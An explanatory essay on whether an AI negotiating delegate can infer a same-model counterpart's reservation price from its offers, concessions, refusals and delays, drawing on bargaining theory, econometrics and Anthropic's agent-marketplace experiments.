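# Can an AI negotiator infer the other side's reservation price when both sides run the same model?

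## Reservation prices, offer policies and delegates that share one model

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. In the simplest case economists study, one seller owns one good, one buyer wants it, and they negotiate only the price. The buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer will pay, and the seller's is the least the seller will accept. Each party knows its own reservation price and has to guess the other's.

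People have begun to delegate bargaining to AI systems. The principal is the person or firm being represented, and the delegate is the AI agent that makes and answers offers for the principal. Two principals on opposite sides of a deal may pick the same model. A twin is a counterpart delegate that runs the same model, and an exact twin also has the same instructions, apart from its role as buyer or seller and its price limit. A delegate that faces a twin has unusual knowledge of its opponent, because it may be able to tell how it would behave in the opponent's position. The question is whether it can use that knowledge to infer the other side's reservation price from the other side's offers.

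### What it costs to have a reservation price found out

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept no less than $20 and the buyer will pay up to $90. The difference, $70, is the surplus, and any price between those limits leaves both better off than no deal. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, write the buyer's gain as v − p and the seller's as p − c, where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. The two gains add up to v − c whatever the price, so the price only divides the surplus. At $60, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $40.

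Suppose the seller finds out about the $90 and can make a final offer that the buyer believes to be final. It asks for $90, or a dollar less, and the buyer loses all or nearly all of its $30. A buyer who found out about the $20 could likewise offer $20, or a dollar more. So both sides distort what they reveal. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) says that whenever there is some chance of a trade, the seller has a reason to overstate her value and the buyer has a reason to understate his.

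Secrecy helps some negotiators more than others. A buyer who cannot pay more than $60 would like the seller to know it, because a seller who thinks he can pay more may ask $90 and lose the sale. But a buyer who could pay more would also claim a $60 limit, so the seller has little reason to believe the claim. Ausubel and colleagues trace strikes and long lawsuits to this difficulty, because a party that cannot prove the strength of its position by talking may have to prove it by enduring a costly dispute. Private information can even prevent deals that both sides would have welcomed.

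### Working back from an offer

Economists call a bargainer's private information its type, which here is mainly its reservation price. An offer policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines a delegate's next offer, answer or delay from its role, its type and the history of the talks. Even if a policy heavily disguises the reservation price, anyone who knows the policy may still be able to infer the price from the delegate's behavior.

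In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983, and that Ausubel and colleagues set out, a buyer and a seller each name one price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they do not trade. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have any reservation price from $0 to $100 (0 to 1 in the original). An equilibrium is a pair of offer policies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In the equilibrium that yields the most surplus on average, the seller names two-thirds of her reservation price plus $25, and the buyer names two-thirds of his plus $8.33.

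With the bicycle, the seller names $38.33 and the buyer $68.33, and they trade at $53.33. Both have misstated their reservation prices by around $20. But anyone who knows the buyer's rule can subtract $8.33 from his offer, multiply by one and a half, and get his reservation price of $90. This is called inversion, which means using a known offer policy to work back from observed behaviour to the private information that produced it. It works here because the policy separates types, meaning that buyers with different reservation prices name different figures. If every buyer named $50, the policy would pool them, and the offer would reveal nothing about a buyer's reservation price.

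The discovery doesn't help the seller in this game, because the game ends with the offers. If she had known about the $90 beforehand, she could have predicted his $68.33 offer, named a price just under it and earned almost $15 more.

Few real policies always make the same offer for a given limit. Language models generate their replies partly at random, so inverting the policy gives a probability for each possible limit. Bayes' rule calculates these probabilities by turning a prior (the belief about the other side's type before observing its behaviour) into a posterior (the belief afterwards).

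Say the seller's delegate thinks the buyer's reservation price is either $60 or $90, with even odds. It also knows the buyer's policy. A buyer with $90 to spend opens at $50 eight times in ten and at $40 otherwise; a buyer with $60 opens at $50 only twice in ten and at $40 otherwise. An offer of $50 arrives. The posterior is:

P(90, given an offer of 50) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

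The numerator is the probability that the buyer has $90 and opens at $50. The denominator is the total probability of a $50 opening from either type of buyer. This one offer moves the odds from even to four to one.

That is enough to change the price. Suppose the seller's delegate can answer with one final demand, and a buyer accepts any demand up to his reservation price. A demand of $60 always sells the bicycle and earns $40 over the seller's $20. A demand of $90 earns $70, but only the richer buyer accepts it. At even odds, the higher demand earns $35 on average, so the delegate should ask $60. At four to one in favor of the richer buyer, it earns $56 on average, so the delegate should ask $90, and a buyer with a reservation price of $90 loses the $30 he would have kept at a price of $60. If the opening offer is $40, the probability that the buyer would pay $90 falls to 0.2, and the delegate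 should still ask $60. Averaged over both openings, using the offer to update the odds raises the seller's expected gain from $40 to $48. The expected gain would be $55 if the offer policy always gave the two buyers different openings, and would stay at $40 if it gave them the same one.

### What a shared model adds

That calculation depended on two numbers, the eight in ten and the two in ten. A human seller might learn them from long experience with buyers, or might never learn them. A delegate facing another that runs the same model could also estimate them by repeatedly generating the opening offer it would make as a buyer of this bicycle, with a limit of $90 and with a limit of $60, and tallying the results.

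The tally could recover only the instructed limit, which is the reservation price the principal gives the delegate and may differ from the principal's true one. If a buyer would pay $90 if he had to but tells his delegate to stop at $75, even perfect inversion would yield $75.

The same model can also follow different offer policies under different instructions. Deng and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain with each other under mirror-image instructions. In early trials, the copies tended to treat the minimum acceptable price as a target and compromise on it. The researchers then added repeated statements to the instructions that the minimum was absolute, and the copies almost stopped compromising on it. Anyone who used a tally of minimums and offers from the early trials to infer the minimums behind the later offers would have been wrong.

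Different data can have the same effect as different instructions. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a market in which buyer and seller both delegate to agents that have mandates, such as a spending cap, and different evidence about what the good is worth. With different evidence, agents can fail to trade even if they follow the same fairness rule. Suppose both bicycle delegates insist on at least half the surplus and know the seller's reservation price is $20, but the seller's delegate estimates the buyer's value at $90 and the buyer's delegate estimates it at $70. The seller's delegate will take no less than $55, and the buyer's delegate will pay no more than $45.

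### One model on both sides in practice

Agents running the same model have already traded real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classifieds market among 69 of the company's employees, who each received a $100 budget. In the run whose deals the participants then carried out, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. The agents listed over 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human intervened once trading began.

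In an interview of under ten minutes, Claude asked each participant what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they wanted to buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a custom system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Agents running the same model therefore had different prices and manners. One participant's agent, for example, talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy at his request.

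That agent also bought a bicycle. It announced that it had up to $100 to spend, and another Opus agent suggested about $75 for a folding bike that needed repair. The buyer countered with $55, and they closed at $65. An observer who knew nothing about either agent's policy could conclude only that the seller's limit was no higher than $65 and the buyer's was no lower. To infer more, the observer would need to know how Opus 4.5 picks a counteroffer when it is given a particular limit and asked to sound like a cowboy.

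Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found that this had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what aggressive buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, the remaining gap of about $1 was not significant. The choice of model mattered more. Across all four runs of the market, two of which mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku 4.5, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

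This is mildly encouraging for inversion, because if tone hardly affects prices, a delegate loses little by not knowing its twin's tone. But the sample was only 69 volunteers from one company, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also notes some tension with other research from 2025, in which prompting strategies did affect how agents performed. The experiment measured sales, prices and satisfaction, and did not test whether any agent worked out another's limit.

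Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel in which Claude agents traded books for employees in six offices. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and again the model made more difference than the instructions. According to Clubic's French news report *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 employees took part, ruthless instructions gained an agent 0.02 points over cooperative ones, and Opus gained 0.12 points over Haiku. The private information was each employee's taste in books, which the agents knew only roughly. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if an opposing agent running the same model could infer these beliefs perfectly from the agent's behaviour, it would therefore get only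 a rough estimate of what the principal wanted.

There is less evidence from outside Anthropic's offices. Agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated a US Treasury trade, within boundaries that Microsoft's treasury department described to its agent, and humans then approved the deal. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* doesn't name either side's model, so the trade can't be counted as a negotiation between two agents running the same model.

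### Five conditions for inversion

Whether a delegate can profit from sharing a model with its counterpart depends on five things, most of which hold by degrees.

1. The counterpart runs the same policy. A shared model helps, but a different version or different instructions can change how a limit turns into an offer. A delegate may also be unsure whether it faces a twin at all.

2. The delegate knows that policy. To have a policy is not yet to know it: a delegate that opens at $50 eight times in ten may give quite another figure when it predicts its own behaviour. Strictly, this knowledge would be enough for inversion against any counterpart, twin or not. The shared model matters because it might supply the knowledge cheaply.

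3. The policy separates types. If buyers with $60 and buyers with $90 both open at $40, the odds stay even, however well the seller's delegate knows the policy.

4. The delegate knows the policy's other inputs. An offer of $50 might come from a patient buyer with $90 or from a hurried one with $60. Some of these inputs could become visible. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report, Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that would verify an agent's instructions and objectives.

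5. The delegate can use the inferred price to gain something. It needs a further move, which the seller in the simultaneous game did not have, and the posterior has to shift far enough to change that move. For the bicycle, a demand of $90 beats one of $60 only when the chance of a $90 buyer exceeds four in seven, or about 57%. An offer that lifted the odds from 50% to 55% would be real evidence about the buyer, and the seller's delegate should still ask $60.

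## Inferring a reservation price from offers, concessions and refusals

Inversion gives an exact answer only if different reservation prices always lead to different offers when everything else stays the same. The offer can be written as f(r, x), where r is the reservation price and x is everything else that affects the offer: the bargainer's role, instructions, patience and beliefs about the other side, and the history of the talks. When the condition holds, f is one-to-one in r for any fixed x, and an observer who knows both f and x can trace each offer to a single reservation price.

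For a random policy to always reveal the exact reservation price, no offer can come from two different reservation prices. The bicycle buyers' policy doesn't meet this condition, because a buyer with $60 and a buyer with $90 both sometimes open at $50. A policy that doesn't meet it can still reveal a range. If every buyer with between $60 and $75 to spend opens at $40, and nobody else does, an offer of $40 shows only that the reservation price is in that range.

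The inference can fail when x is unknown, even if f passes the test. An offer is a single number, which usually isn't enough to determine both x and the reservation price, although several moves sometimes are.

### Sealed offers

Only some equilibria of the sealed-offer game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in 1983 pass this test. In the game, the two sides name their prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the prices cross. Their paper, *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, finds that each side's equilibrium offer moves in one direction as its own reservation price rises, and also depends on what that side thinks the other's reservation price is.

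In the game's linear equilibrium, each side offers two-thirds of its reservation price plus a constant. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* (2012) derives these rules from a trade-off each side faces, assuming reservation prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100.

Take a buyer with reservation price v who is considering a bid of b. He expects asks to lie evenly along a range that starts at some lowest ask, a. If he raises his bid by a dollar, he also trades with sellers whose asks fall within that extra dollar. He pays them about b, so each of those trades is worth v − b to him. But the midpoint rises by 50 cents in every trade he would have made anyway, and those trades come from sellers with asks between a and b. Since asks lie evenly, there are b − a times as many of these sellers. At the best bid the gain equals the cost:

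v − b = (b − a) ÷ 2, which gives b = 2v/3 + a/3

The seller's problem is the mirror image. Call her reservation price c, her ask s and the highest bid she might meet h. By raising her ask a dollar, she loses the buyers whose bids fall within that dollar, each worth s − c to her, and gains 50 cents from every buyer who bids between s and h:

s − c = (h − s) ÷ 2, which gives s = 2c/3 + h/3

The lowest ask, a, comes from a seller with a reservation price of zero, so a = h/3. The highest bid, h, comes from a buyer with a reservation price of $100, so h = $66.67 + a/3. The only solution is a = $25 and h = $75. The buyer therefore adds a/3, or $8.33, and the seller adds h/3, or $25. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bid is 2v/3 + 1/12 and the ask is 2c/3 + 1/4. Both rules are linear, so evenly spread reservation prices produce evenly spread offers, as each side assumed.

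Inverting the rules gives a buyer's reservation price as 1.5 times his bid minus $12.50, and a seller's as 1.5 times her ask minus $37.50. If the buyer would pay up to $70 and the seller would accept as little as $55, he bids $55, she asks $61.67, and they don't trade. Anyone who knows the rules can work out from the two offers that a deal would have created $15 of surplus.

The parties miss the deal because their offers cross only when the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Ausubel and colleagues calculate a probability of 7/32, or about 22%, that the offers reveal a surplus the parties must then forgo. They report the criticism that both parties have to walk away from gains they know about. If the parties could reopen the talks, inferring a reservation price from an offer would become profitable, so the buyer would have reason to bid differently in the first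 place.

Even in this equilibrium, some offers are poor evidence of a reservation price. A seller who needs more than $75 can't sell, because no buyer bids above $75, so any ask above $75 serves her equally well. The formula would still turn her ask into a reservation price, but she has no reason to follow it. Buyers who won't pay $25 are in the same position. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the chance that at least one party knows there will be no trade is 7/16.

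The buyer's bid also depends on the lowest ask he expects. Suppose a buyer with a reservation price of $70 thinks that asks start at $40 instead of $25. He bids $60, which is two-thirds of $70 plus a third of $40. A seller who knew the usual rule but not the buyer's belief would infer a reservation price of $77.50.

That $60 bid could also come from a different equilibrium, in which every buyer with a reservation price of at least $60 bids $60 and every other buyer bids nothing. Every seller who would accept $60 asks $60, and every other seller asks $100. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, since a buyer who bids more than $60 only pays more and a buyer who bids less gets nothing. The same construction works at any price, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. In this equilibrium, a $60 bid shows only that the buyer's reservation price is at least $60. The buyer with a reservation price of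 $70 and the seller with one of $55 trade at $60, so they do better in this equilibrium even though it reveals less.

*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for this game. In one, offers change smoothly with the reservation price. In the other, offers change in steps, so bargainers whose reservation prices fall on the same step make the same offer. Some of these equilibria capture as much surplus as private information allows, while others capture none. According to the paper, this range of outcomes is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the game in practice, unless bargainers happen to stick to straight-line rules.

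Some evidence suggests that people do. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which the subjects captured much of the available surplus and behaved in a way "qualitatively consistent" with the linear equilibrium. Inferring a reservation price from a bid requires a closer match than that. A buyer who bid nine-tenths of his reservation price would also follow a straight line, but a seller who applied the equilibrium formula to his bid would infer a reservation price of $82 when it was actually $70.

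### Concessions

Now suppose the seller's delegate lowers its ask each round by a fixed fraction k of the distance between its current ask and its limit. If the ask is A and the limit is L, the next ask is A − k(A − L).

The delegate asks $100 and then $92. The $8 drop is k times the distance from $100 to the limit. If k is 0.2, that distance is $40 and the limit is $60. If k is 0.4, the distance is $20 and the limit is $80. An observer who doesn't know k can't tell whether the limit is $60, $80 or one of the many other values that fit.

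A third ask determines both k and the limit, because each drop is 1 − k times the previous one. If the third ask is $85.60, the second drop is $6.40, or 80% of the first, so k is 0.2 and the limit is $60. If the third ask is $87.20, the second drop is $4.80, or 60% of the first, so k is 0.4 and the limit is $80.

This works only if the asks follow the rule precisely. To get the limit, the observer divides the drop by k, which multiplies any error in the drop by 1/k. The limit is therefore harder to estimate when a delegate concedes slowly. An error of $1 in the second ask moves the estimated limit by $5 when k is 0.2 and by $2.50 when k is 0.4.

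The problem gets much worse if the observer also has to estimate k. The table shows the results of different third asks when the first two were $100 and $92.

| Third ask | Estimated k | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| $85 | 0.125 | $36.00 |
| $86 | 0.25 | $68.00 |
| $87 | 0.375 | $78.67 |
| $88 | 0.5 | $84.00 |

A delegate with a limit of $60 that rounds $85.60 to $86 would appear to have a limit of $68, while rounding down to $85 would make its limit appear to be $36. Knowing k beforehand would help a great deal here, and a delegate might hope to learn it by observing its own concessions.

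Other concession rules can hide the limit for longer. Suppose a seller's delegate starts at $100 and lowers its ask by the same amount each round, so that it reaches its limit at its deadline. A drop of $4 a round fits both a limit of $60 with ten rounds to go and a limit of $80 with five. An observer who doesn't know the deadline can't tell these cases apart until after the fifth drop, to $80, when a delegate with the $80 limit stops and one with the $60 limit goes on to $76.

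Software negotiators have used explicit rules for making offers since at least the 1990s. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings defined tactics for making opening offers, judging proposals and making counter-proposals. Their agents bargained over the provision of a service, and the researchers demonstrated the model on business process management. If a program follows such a rule, anyone who knows the rule and its settings can work backwards from its offers to its reservation price.

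Other researchers built programs that learn about the opponent, which the field calls opponent modelling. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian Learning in Negotiation*, described Bazaar, a system that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as offers arrive, and found that learning helped. Lecture slides from UPC, a university in Barcelona, give some of the figures. Zeng and Sycara ran 500 randomly generated negotiations in each of three conditions. All agents considered their own reservation price, but only those that learned also considered an estimate of the opponent's. When both agents learned, they scored 0.22 on a measure of joint utility and exchanged 24 proposals on average, compared with 0.18 and 34 when neither did.

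The split between buyer and supplier was 0.49 to 0.51 in both conditions. So when both sides could make the inference, it mainly helped them reach better deals sooner, without shifting the gains to one of them. But these are early results from simple simulated agents, and they are little evidence of what happens when a bargainer disguises its limit.

Later programs have tried to estimate the deadline and the limit together. One method fits concession curves to the opponent's past offers and gives more weight to the combinations of limit and deadline that fit best. This method assumes that the opponent's curve belongs to a particular family. It also needs enough offers to fit a curve, and many negotiations end after only a few.

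### Refusals

A buyer may refuse a price below his reservation price because he expects a better one later, so a refusal doesn't prove that the price was above his reservation price.

Let p be the price the seller quotes now and q the price the buyer expects next round. Let d be his discount factor, meaning the value he puts today on a dollar of gain that arrives one round later. If d is 0.8, waiting a round costs him a fifth of his gain. A buyer with reservation price v gains v − p if he accepts now and expects a gain worth d(v − q) if he waits. He accepts when

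v − p ≥ d(v − q), which means v ≥ (p − dq) ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose the seller quotes $70, the buyer expects $66 next, and d is 0.8. The cutoff is (70 − 52.80) ÷ 0.2, or $86. A refusal shows only that the buyer's reservation price is below $86. A buyer whose reservation price is $80 would gain $10 by accepting now, but a gain of $14 next round is worth $11.20 to him today, so he waits.

The cutoff can also be written as p + (p − q) × d/(1 − d). With d at 0.8, it rises by $4 for every dollar that the buyer expects the price to fall. If he expects no fall, the cutoff is $70, and a refusal means that his reservation price is below $70. If he expects the price to fall to $66 but is more patient, with d at 0.9, the cutoff is $106. If no buyer's reservation price is above $100, every buyer refuses, so the seller learns nothing from a refusal.

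The seller therefore has to know the buyer's patience, his forecast of her next price, and how he weighs the two. If the buyer's delegate runs the same model as the seller's, it might make the same forecast that hers would, which could help. But patience may come from the principal's circumstances and the delegate's instructions.

There would be a cutoff with other numbers too. Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1985 result by Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole for negotiations in which one side's reservation price is private and the other side makes the offers. If the buyer's reservation price is the private one, then in any equilibrium he accepts an offer if that price is high enough and refuses otherwise. To see why, suppose a buyer whose reservation price is $80 prefers to refuse. A buyer whose reservation price is $75 could copy whatever the first buyer would do afterwards and so expect the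 same chance of a deal and the same payments. The good is worth less to him, so he loses less by waiting and should refuse too.

Successive refusals therefore lower the top of the seller's range of estimates. In the example, suppose the price falls to $66 and the buyer then expects $63 next. The new cutoff is $78, so a second refusal rules out reservation prices from $78 to $86. If he had accepted $66, she would have learned that his reservation price was between $78 and $86, but too late to raise the price.

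Counteroffers are harder to interpret. Bayes' rule can't be used to interpret an offer that the equilibrium policy would never make at any reservation price. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the seller in an equilibrium can then believe almost anything, including that the buyer is eager. Fear of seeming eager can keep buyers from making such offers, which is one reason these games have so many equilibria.

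### Recovering valuations from past auctions and negotiations

Economists face a similar problem when they study records of past sales. They see what people bid or offered and want to know how much those people valued the goods. In 2000, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong published a solution for first-price auctions, in which everyone submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Larsen and Zhang (2026), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation*, give the formula:

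v = b + G(b) ÷ [(m − 1) × g(b)]

Here v is the bidder's value, b is the bid and m is the number of bidders. G(b) is the share of bids below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b, or how thickly they cluster there. A bidder who raises his bid slightly is more likely to win but pays more if he would have won anyway. If b is his best bid, these two effects cancel, and solving for v gives the formula.

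In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, two bidders each think the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and in equilibrium each bids half of what the good is worth to him. If values run from $0 to $100, bids are spread evenly from $0 to $50. At a bid of $30, 60% of bids are lower, and each one-dollar interval contains 2% of bids. The formula gives $30 + 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or $60, which is the bidder's true value. The economist can work this out without knowing that bidders halve their values, as long as she has a record of bids and assumes that each bidder chose well against the others.

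Reservation prices are harder to infer in bargaining. In an earlier, 2017 version of their paper, Larsen and Zhang say that the usual method of inverting best responses fails in the sealed-offer game unless the economist already knows which equilibrium the parties played and how much weight each offer gets in the price. For example, the $60 bid comes from a buyer with a reservation price of $77.50 in the linear equilibrium, but from any buyer with a reservation price of $60 or more in the single-price one.

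Larsen and Zhang propose getting round this by treating each possible action as an item on a menu. An action gives a buyer some probability P of getting the good, at an average payment of T. This average counts cases with no deal as payments of zero. A buyer with reservation price v expects to gain vP − T from the action. An economist with records of many similar negotiations can estimate P and T for each action without knowing the rules of the game.

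Suppose the records show three possible bids:

| Bid | Chance of a deal | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | $16 |
| Middle | 50% | $30 |
| High | 70% | $46 |

Suppose a buyer chooses the middle of three bids. The high bid would have raised his chance of a deal by 20 percentage points and his expected payment by $16. That is equivalent to paying $80 for a certain deal ($16 / 0.20), so he must value the good at $80 or less. Choosing the middle bid over the low one also raised his chance by 20 percentage points, and it raised his expected payment by $14. That is equivalent to paying $70 for a certain deal, so he must value the good at $70 or more.

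More finely spaced bids bring the two bounds closer together. If bids can vary continuously and each reservation price leads to a different bid, the bounds meet, and v equals the rate at which T rises divided by the rate at which P rises. If several types make the same bid, Larsen and Zhang prove that this information can only narrow v to an interval.

The method works for both equilibria of the sealed-offer game, and the economist doesn't need to know in advance which one produced the data. With data from the linear equilibrium, it gives the buyer's reservation price as one and a half times the bid, minus $12.50, the same result as direct inversion. In the single-price equilibrium at $60, the menu has only two items, bidding nothing and bidding $60, and the method gives the correct result that a buyer who bids $60 has a reservation price of at least $60.

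But she needs many records, and they must come from the same equilibrium or from equilibria she can tell apart. Larsen and Zhang call this assumption strong. Knowing the rules still helps. In simulated first-price auctions, the older formula clearly outperformed theirs because it used the first-price rule.

The menu method, like the auction formula, also assumes that the person whose value the economist wants to know chooses the best available action. If an AI delegate makes poor offers, the method will attribute them to a reservation price that would have made them sensible. Inversion through a known policy doesn't have this weakness, because a delegate that knows its twin always bids $10 too much can subtract the $10. This is perhaps the strongest reason to think that a shared model could add something to what an economist can already do.

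Longer negotiations add another difficulty because the record shows what each side did but not what it would have done after other offers. Larsen and Zhang compare a complete strategy to the instructions a player might give an agent to play on her behalf. Economists almost never see such instructions, but they may see a first offer or some other fact that is related to one side's strategy and unrelated to the other's. If it changes one-for-one with that side's reservation price, they can still recover the price exactly. If the relation is looser, the method gives only bounds on a bargainer's gains or, under further assumptions, an estimate of the average reservation price.

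Larsen and Zhang studied wholesale used-car auctions, where the seller sets a secret reserve price and negotiates with the highest bidder if the bid falls short. The 2018 version of their paper infers sellers' values from these secret reserves. In the 2017 version, the estimated distribution of values was close to bounds that Larsen had estimated earlier from bargaining outcomes in the same data. This is encouraging, but the sellers were car-trade businesses that did this regularly, and their secret reserves are much better evidence than a negotiator would normally have about the other side.

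Freyberger and Larsen (2023), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, use much weaker assumptions to study eBay listings that allow buyers to make offers. They assume only that people don't offer or accept a price that would leave them worse off than no deal, and don't quit when the price on the table would leave them better off.

If a phone is listed at $200, the buyer offers $130, the seller counters at $180 and the buyer quits, then the buyer's reservation price is between $130 and $180. The seller's is $180 or less, with no lower bound except zero because she never quit. These conclusions need no knowledge of either side's policy, but they are not very precise. In the 14,557 negotiations that Freyberger and Larsen analysed, covering 44 products on the American site in 2012 and 2013, only 30% ended in a sale. When there was no sale, the buyer's best offer averaged 63%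 of the list price and the seller's lowest averaged 98%.

They narrow the bounds by adding assumptions about how offers relate to values. Suppose a seller with a higher list price never has a lower reservation price. If another seller lists the same phone at $220 and accepts $150, her reservation price is at most $150, so the seller who listed at $200 also has a reservation price of at most $150.

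The data sometimes contradict this assumption, because the lower bound it implies is above the upper bound. This may happen because the buyer and seller can both see differences between items that the data don't record, such as a cracked screen in a photograph. A damaged phone and an undamaged one can have different list prices even if their owners are equally eager to sell. Freyberger and Larsen get consistent results when they assume only that a higher first offer makes a higher reservation price more likely.

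Even under these weaker assumptions, for the median product, at least 35% of negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did ended without a sale. Across products, this minimum ranged from 13% to 53%.

Their estimates describe populations of buyers and sellers, so a delegate could use them as a prior but would still have to learn about the particular person it faced. They also define a reservation price by what each person could get elsewhere. A buyer may value a bicycle at $90, but if he expects to gain $20 by continuing to look, he will pay at most $70 for it. His delegate's offers could reveal the $70 but not the $90, and the $70 would change as soon as he found a better bicycle.

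## Inferring a reservation price from delay

A buyer who takes a week to answer an offer may be busy, or he may be waiting on purpose to show that he has little to gain from the deal.

### Why a seller might believe a buyer who waits

Suppose the seller of the bicycle asks $55, and each day of delay reduces the value of a buyer's gain by 5%. A buyer with a reservation price of $90 would gain $35, so a day's delay costs him $1.75. A buyer with a reservation price of $60 would gain $5, so the same delay costs him 25 cents. If waiting a day would lower the price by $1, the $60 buyer should wait and the $90 buyer should buy now.

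More generally, a buyer with reservation price v who pays p after a delay of t has a gain worth e^(−rt) × (v − p) to him today, where r is his discount rate, the rate at which a gain loses value with time. While he waits, he loses r × (v − p) per unit of time, so a buyer who values the good more loses more. Economists call this the single-crossing property, because if you draw a curve through the combinations of price and delay that each buyer finds equally good, any two buyers' curves cross only once. Merely claiming to have a $60 limit, by contrast, involves the same loss for every buyer. The inference is reversed for sellers. A seller with a low reservation price gains more from a sale, so a long wait suggests a high reservation price.

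In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) built a model on this idea by letting bargainers choose how long to wait between offers. According to Cramton's (1992) summary in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, everyone in the model knows the seller's reservation price, and the buyer is one of two types with sufficiently different reservation prices.

In the bicycle example, everyone knows the seller would accept as little as $20, but she doesn't know whether the buyer's reservation price is $90 or $60. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two equally impatient sides who know each other's reservation prices would split the surplus about evenly if offers could follow each other quickly. A $90 buyer would then pay $55, and a $60 buyer would pay $40. Because the seller can't tell them apart, a $90 buyer can either pay $55 now and gain $35, or pretend to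 be a $60 buyer, pay $40 later and gain $50. To deter him from pretending, the wait has to cut the value of the later gain from $50 to $35, which takes about seven days at a discount rate of 5% a day.

A $60 buyer would gain only $5 by paying $55 now. If he waits the seven days and pays $40, he gains $20, which is worth $14 to him today. So he waits, while the $90 buyer pays at once, and the seller learns which one she faces. The delay that reveals this costs 30% of the $40 surplus between her and the $60 buyer.

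Admati and Perry found that for some parameter values, delay occurs in the only equilibrium that meets an intuitive restriction on beliefs. The delay doesn't vanish even if offers can follow each other almost instantly, which matters for software that can answer in seconds. Cramton notes that in related models where bargainers can't choose to hold back an offer and the buyer's strategy doesn't change with time alone, faster offers make the delay disappear and push the seller's price down to her reservation price.

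### When neither side knows the other's price

Cramton extended the model to the case where both reservation prices are private and can take any value in a range. Either side may make the first offer, at any time. Whoever makes an offer can't change it until the other side replies. Both sides have the same discount rate, and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

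In the equilibrium he constructs, both sides start by waiting. The bargainers with the most to gain, sellers with low reservation prices and buyers with high ones, make their offers first. The longer both sides wait, the smaller the surplus is likely to be. If reservation prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the discount rate is 10% a day, three days without an offer imply that the seller's price is above about $10 and the buyer's is below about $90. A buyer who would pay less than $10 then gives up, because no remaining seller would accept that little.

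One of Cramton's examples has a seller with a reservation price of $10 and a buyer with one of $40 (0.1 and 0.4 on his scale). With the same discount rate, and no minimum time between offers, his formulas give the following sequence:

1. The seller makes the first offer after about three days. Only a seller with a reservation price of $10 would do so at that moment, so her timing reveals her price.

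2. She asks $40, the even split between herself and a buyer with a reservation price of $70. Any buyer with $70 or more to spend accepts. A buyer with exactly $70 is indifferent, because if he made an immediate counteroffer he would pay the same.

3. The $40 buyer would gain nothing at $40. He waits about seven more days and offers $25, which is halfway between $10 and $40. The length of his wait convinces the seller that he is telling the truth, and she accepts.

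The deal takes ten days, by which time the $30 surplus is worth only about $11 in day-one terms.

The $70 buyer and the $55 seller who missed their deal in the sealed-offer game would trade here at $62.50, but only after 19 days, when the delay would have reduced the value of their $15 surplus to about $2. Every pair that can gain from trading eventually trades. According to Cramton, sellers with reservation prices above $57 prefer this outcome to the sealed-offer outcome.

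In Cramton's model, the bargainers signal their reservation prices by waiting, and each price splits the gains from trade as it would under full information, given what the waiting has revealed. They signal through delay rather than price because an eager seller can copy a high price more easily than a long wait.

### Working back from the wait

The seller can infer the buyer's reservation price from how long the buyer waits. Let s be her reservation price, which her first offer revealed, and let b be the reservation price of a buyer who would have been just willing to accept that offer. Let v be the reservation price she infers from a further delay of D.

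When replies can be quick, the buyer ends up paying the midpoint of s and v. His gain is then (v − s) ÷ 2, so waiting costs him r × (v − s) ÷ 2 a day. Waiting also helps him, because it lowers the seller's estimate of v, and each dollar off the estimate takes 50 cents off the price. For a buyer to have no reason to wait longer or less long than his type should, the cost and the benefit have to be equal:

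r × (v − s) ÷ 2 = (daily fall in v) ÷ 2

The seller's estimate of the surplus, v − s, must therefore shrink at the discount rate, starting from b − s. This gives

v = s + (b − s) × e^(−rD ÷ d)

Here d is the discount factor over the minimum time between offers, and D is only the waiting time beyond that minimum. With quick replies, d is close to 1.

Suppose s is $10, b is $70 and the buyer makes his counteroffer after five days. His reservation price is about $46 if the discount rate is 10% a day, and about $57 if it is 5% (0.46 and 0.57 on the scale from 0 to 1). The delay depends on both the reservation price and the discount rate, so a seller who doesn't know the rate can't infer the exact price.

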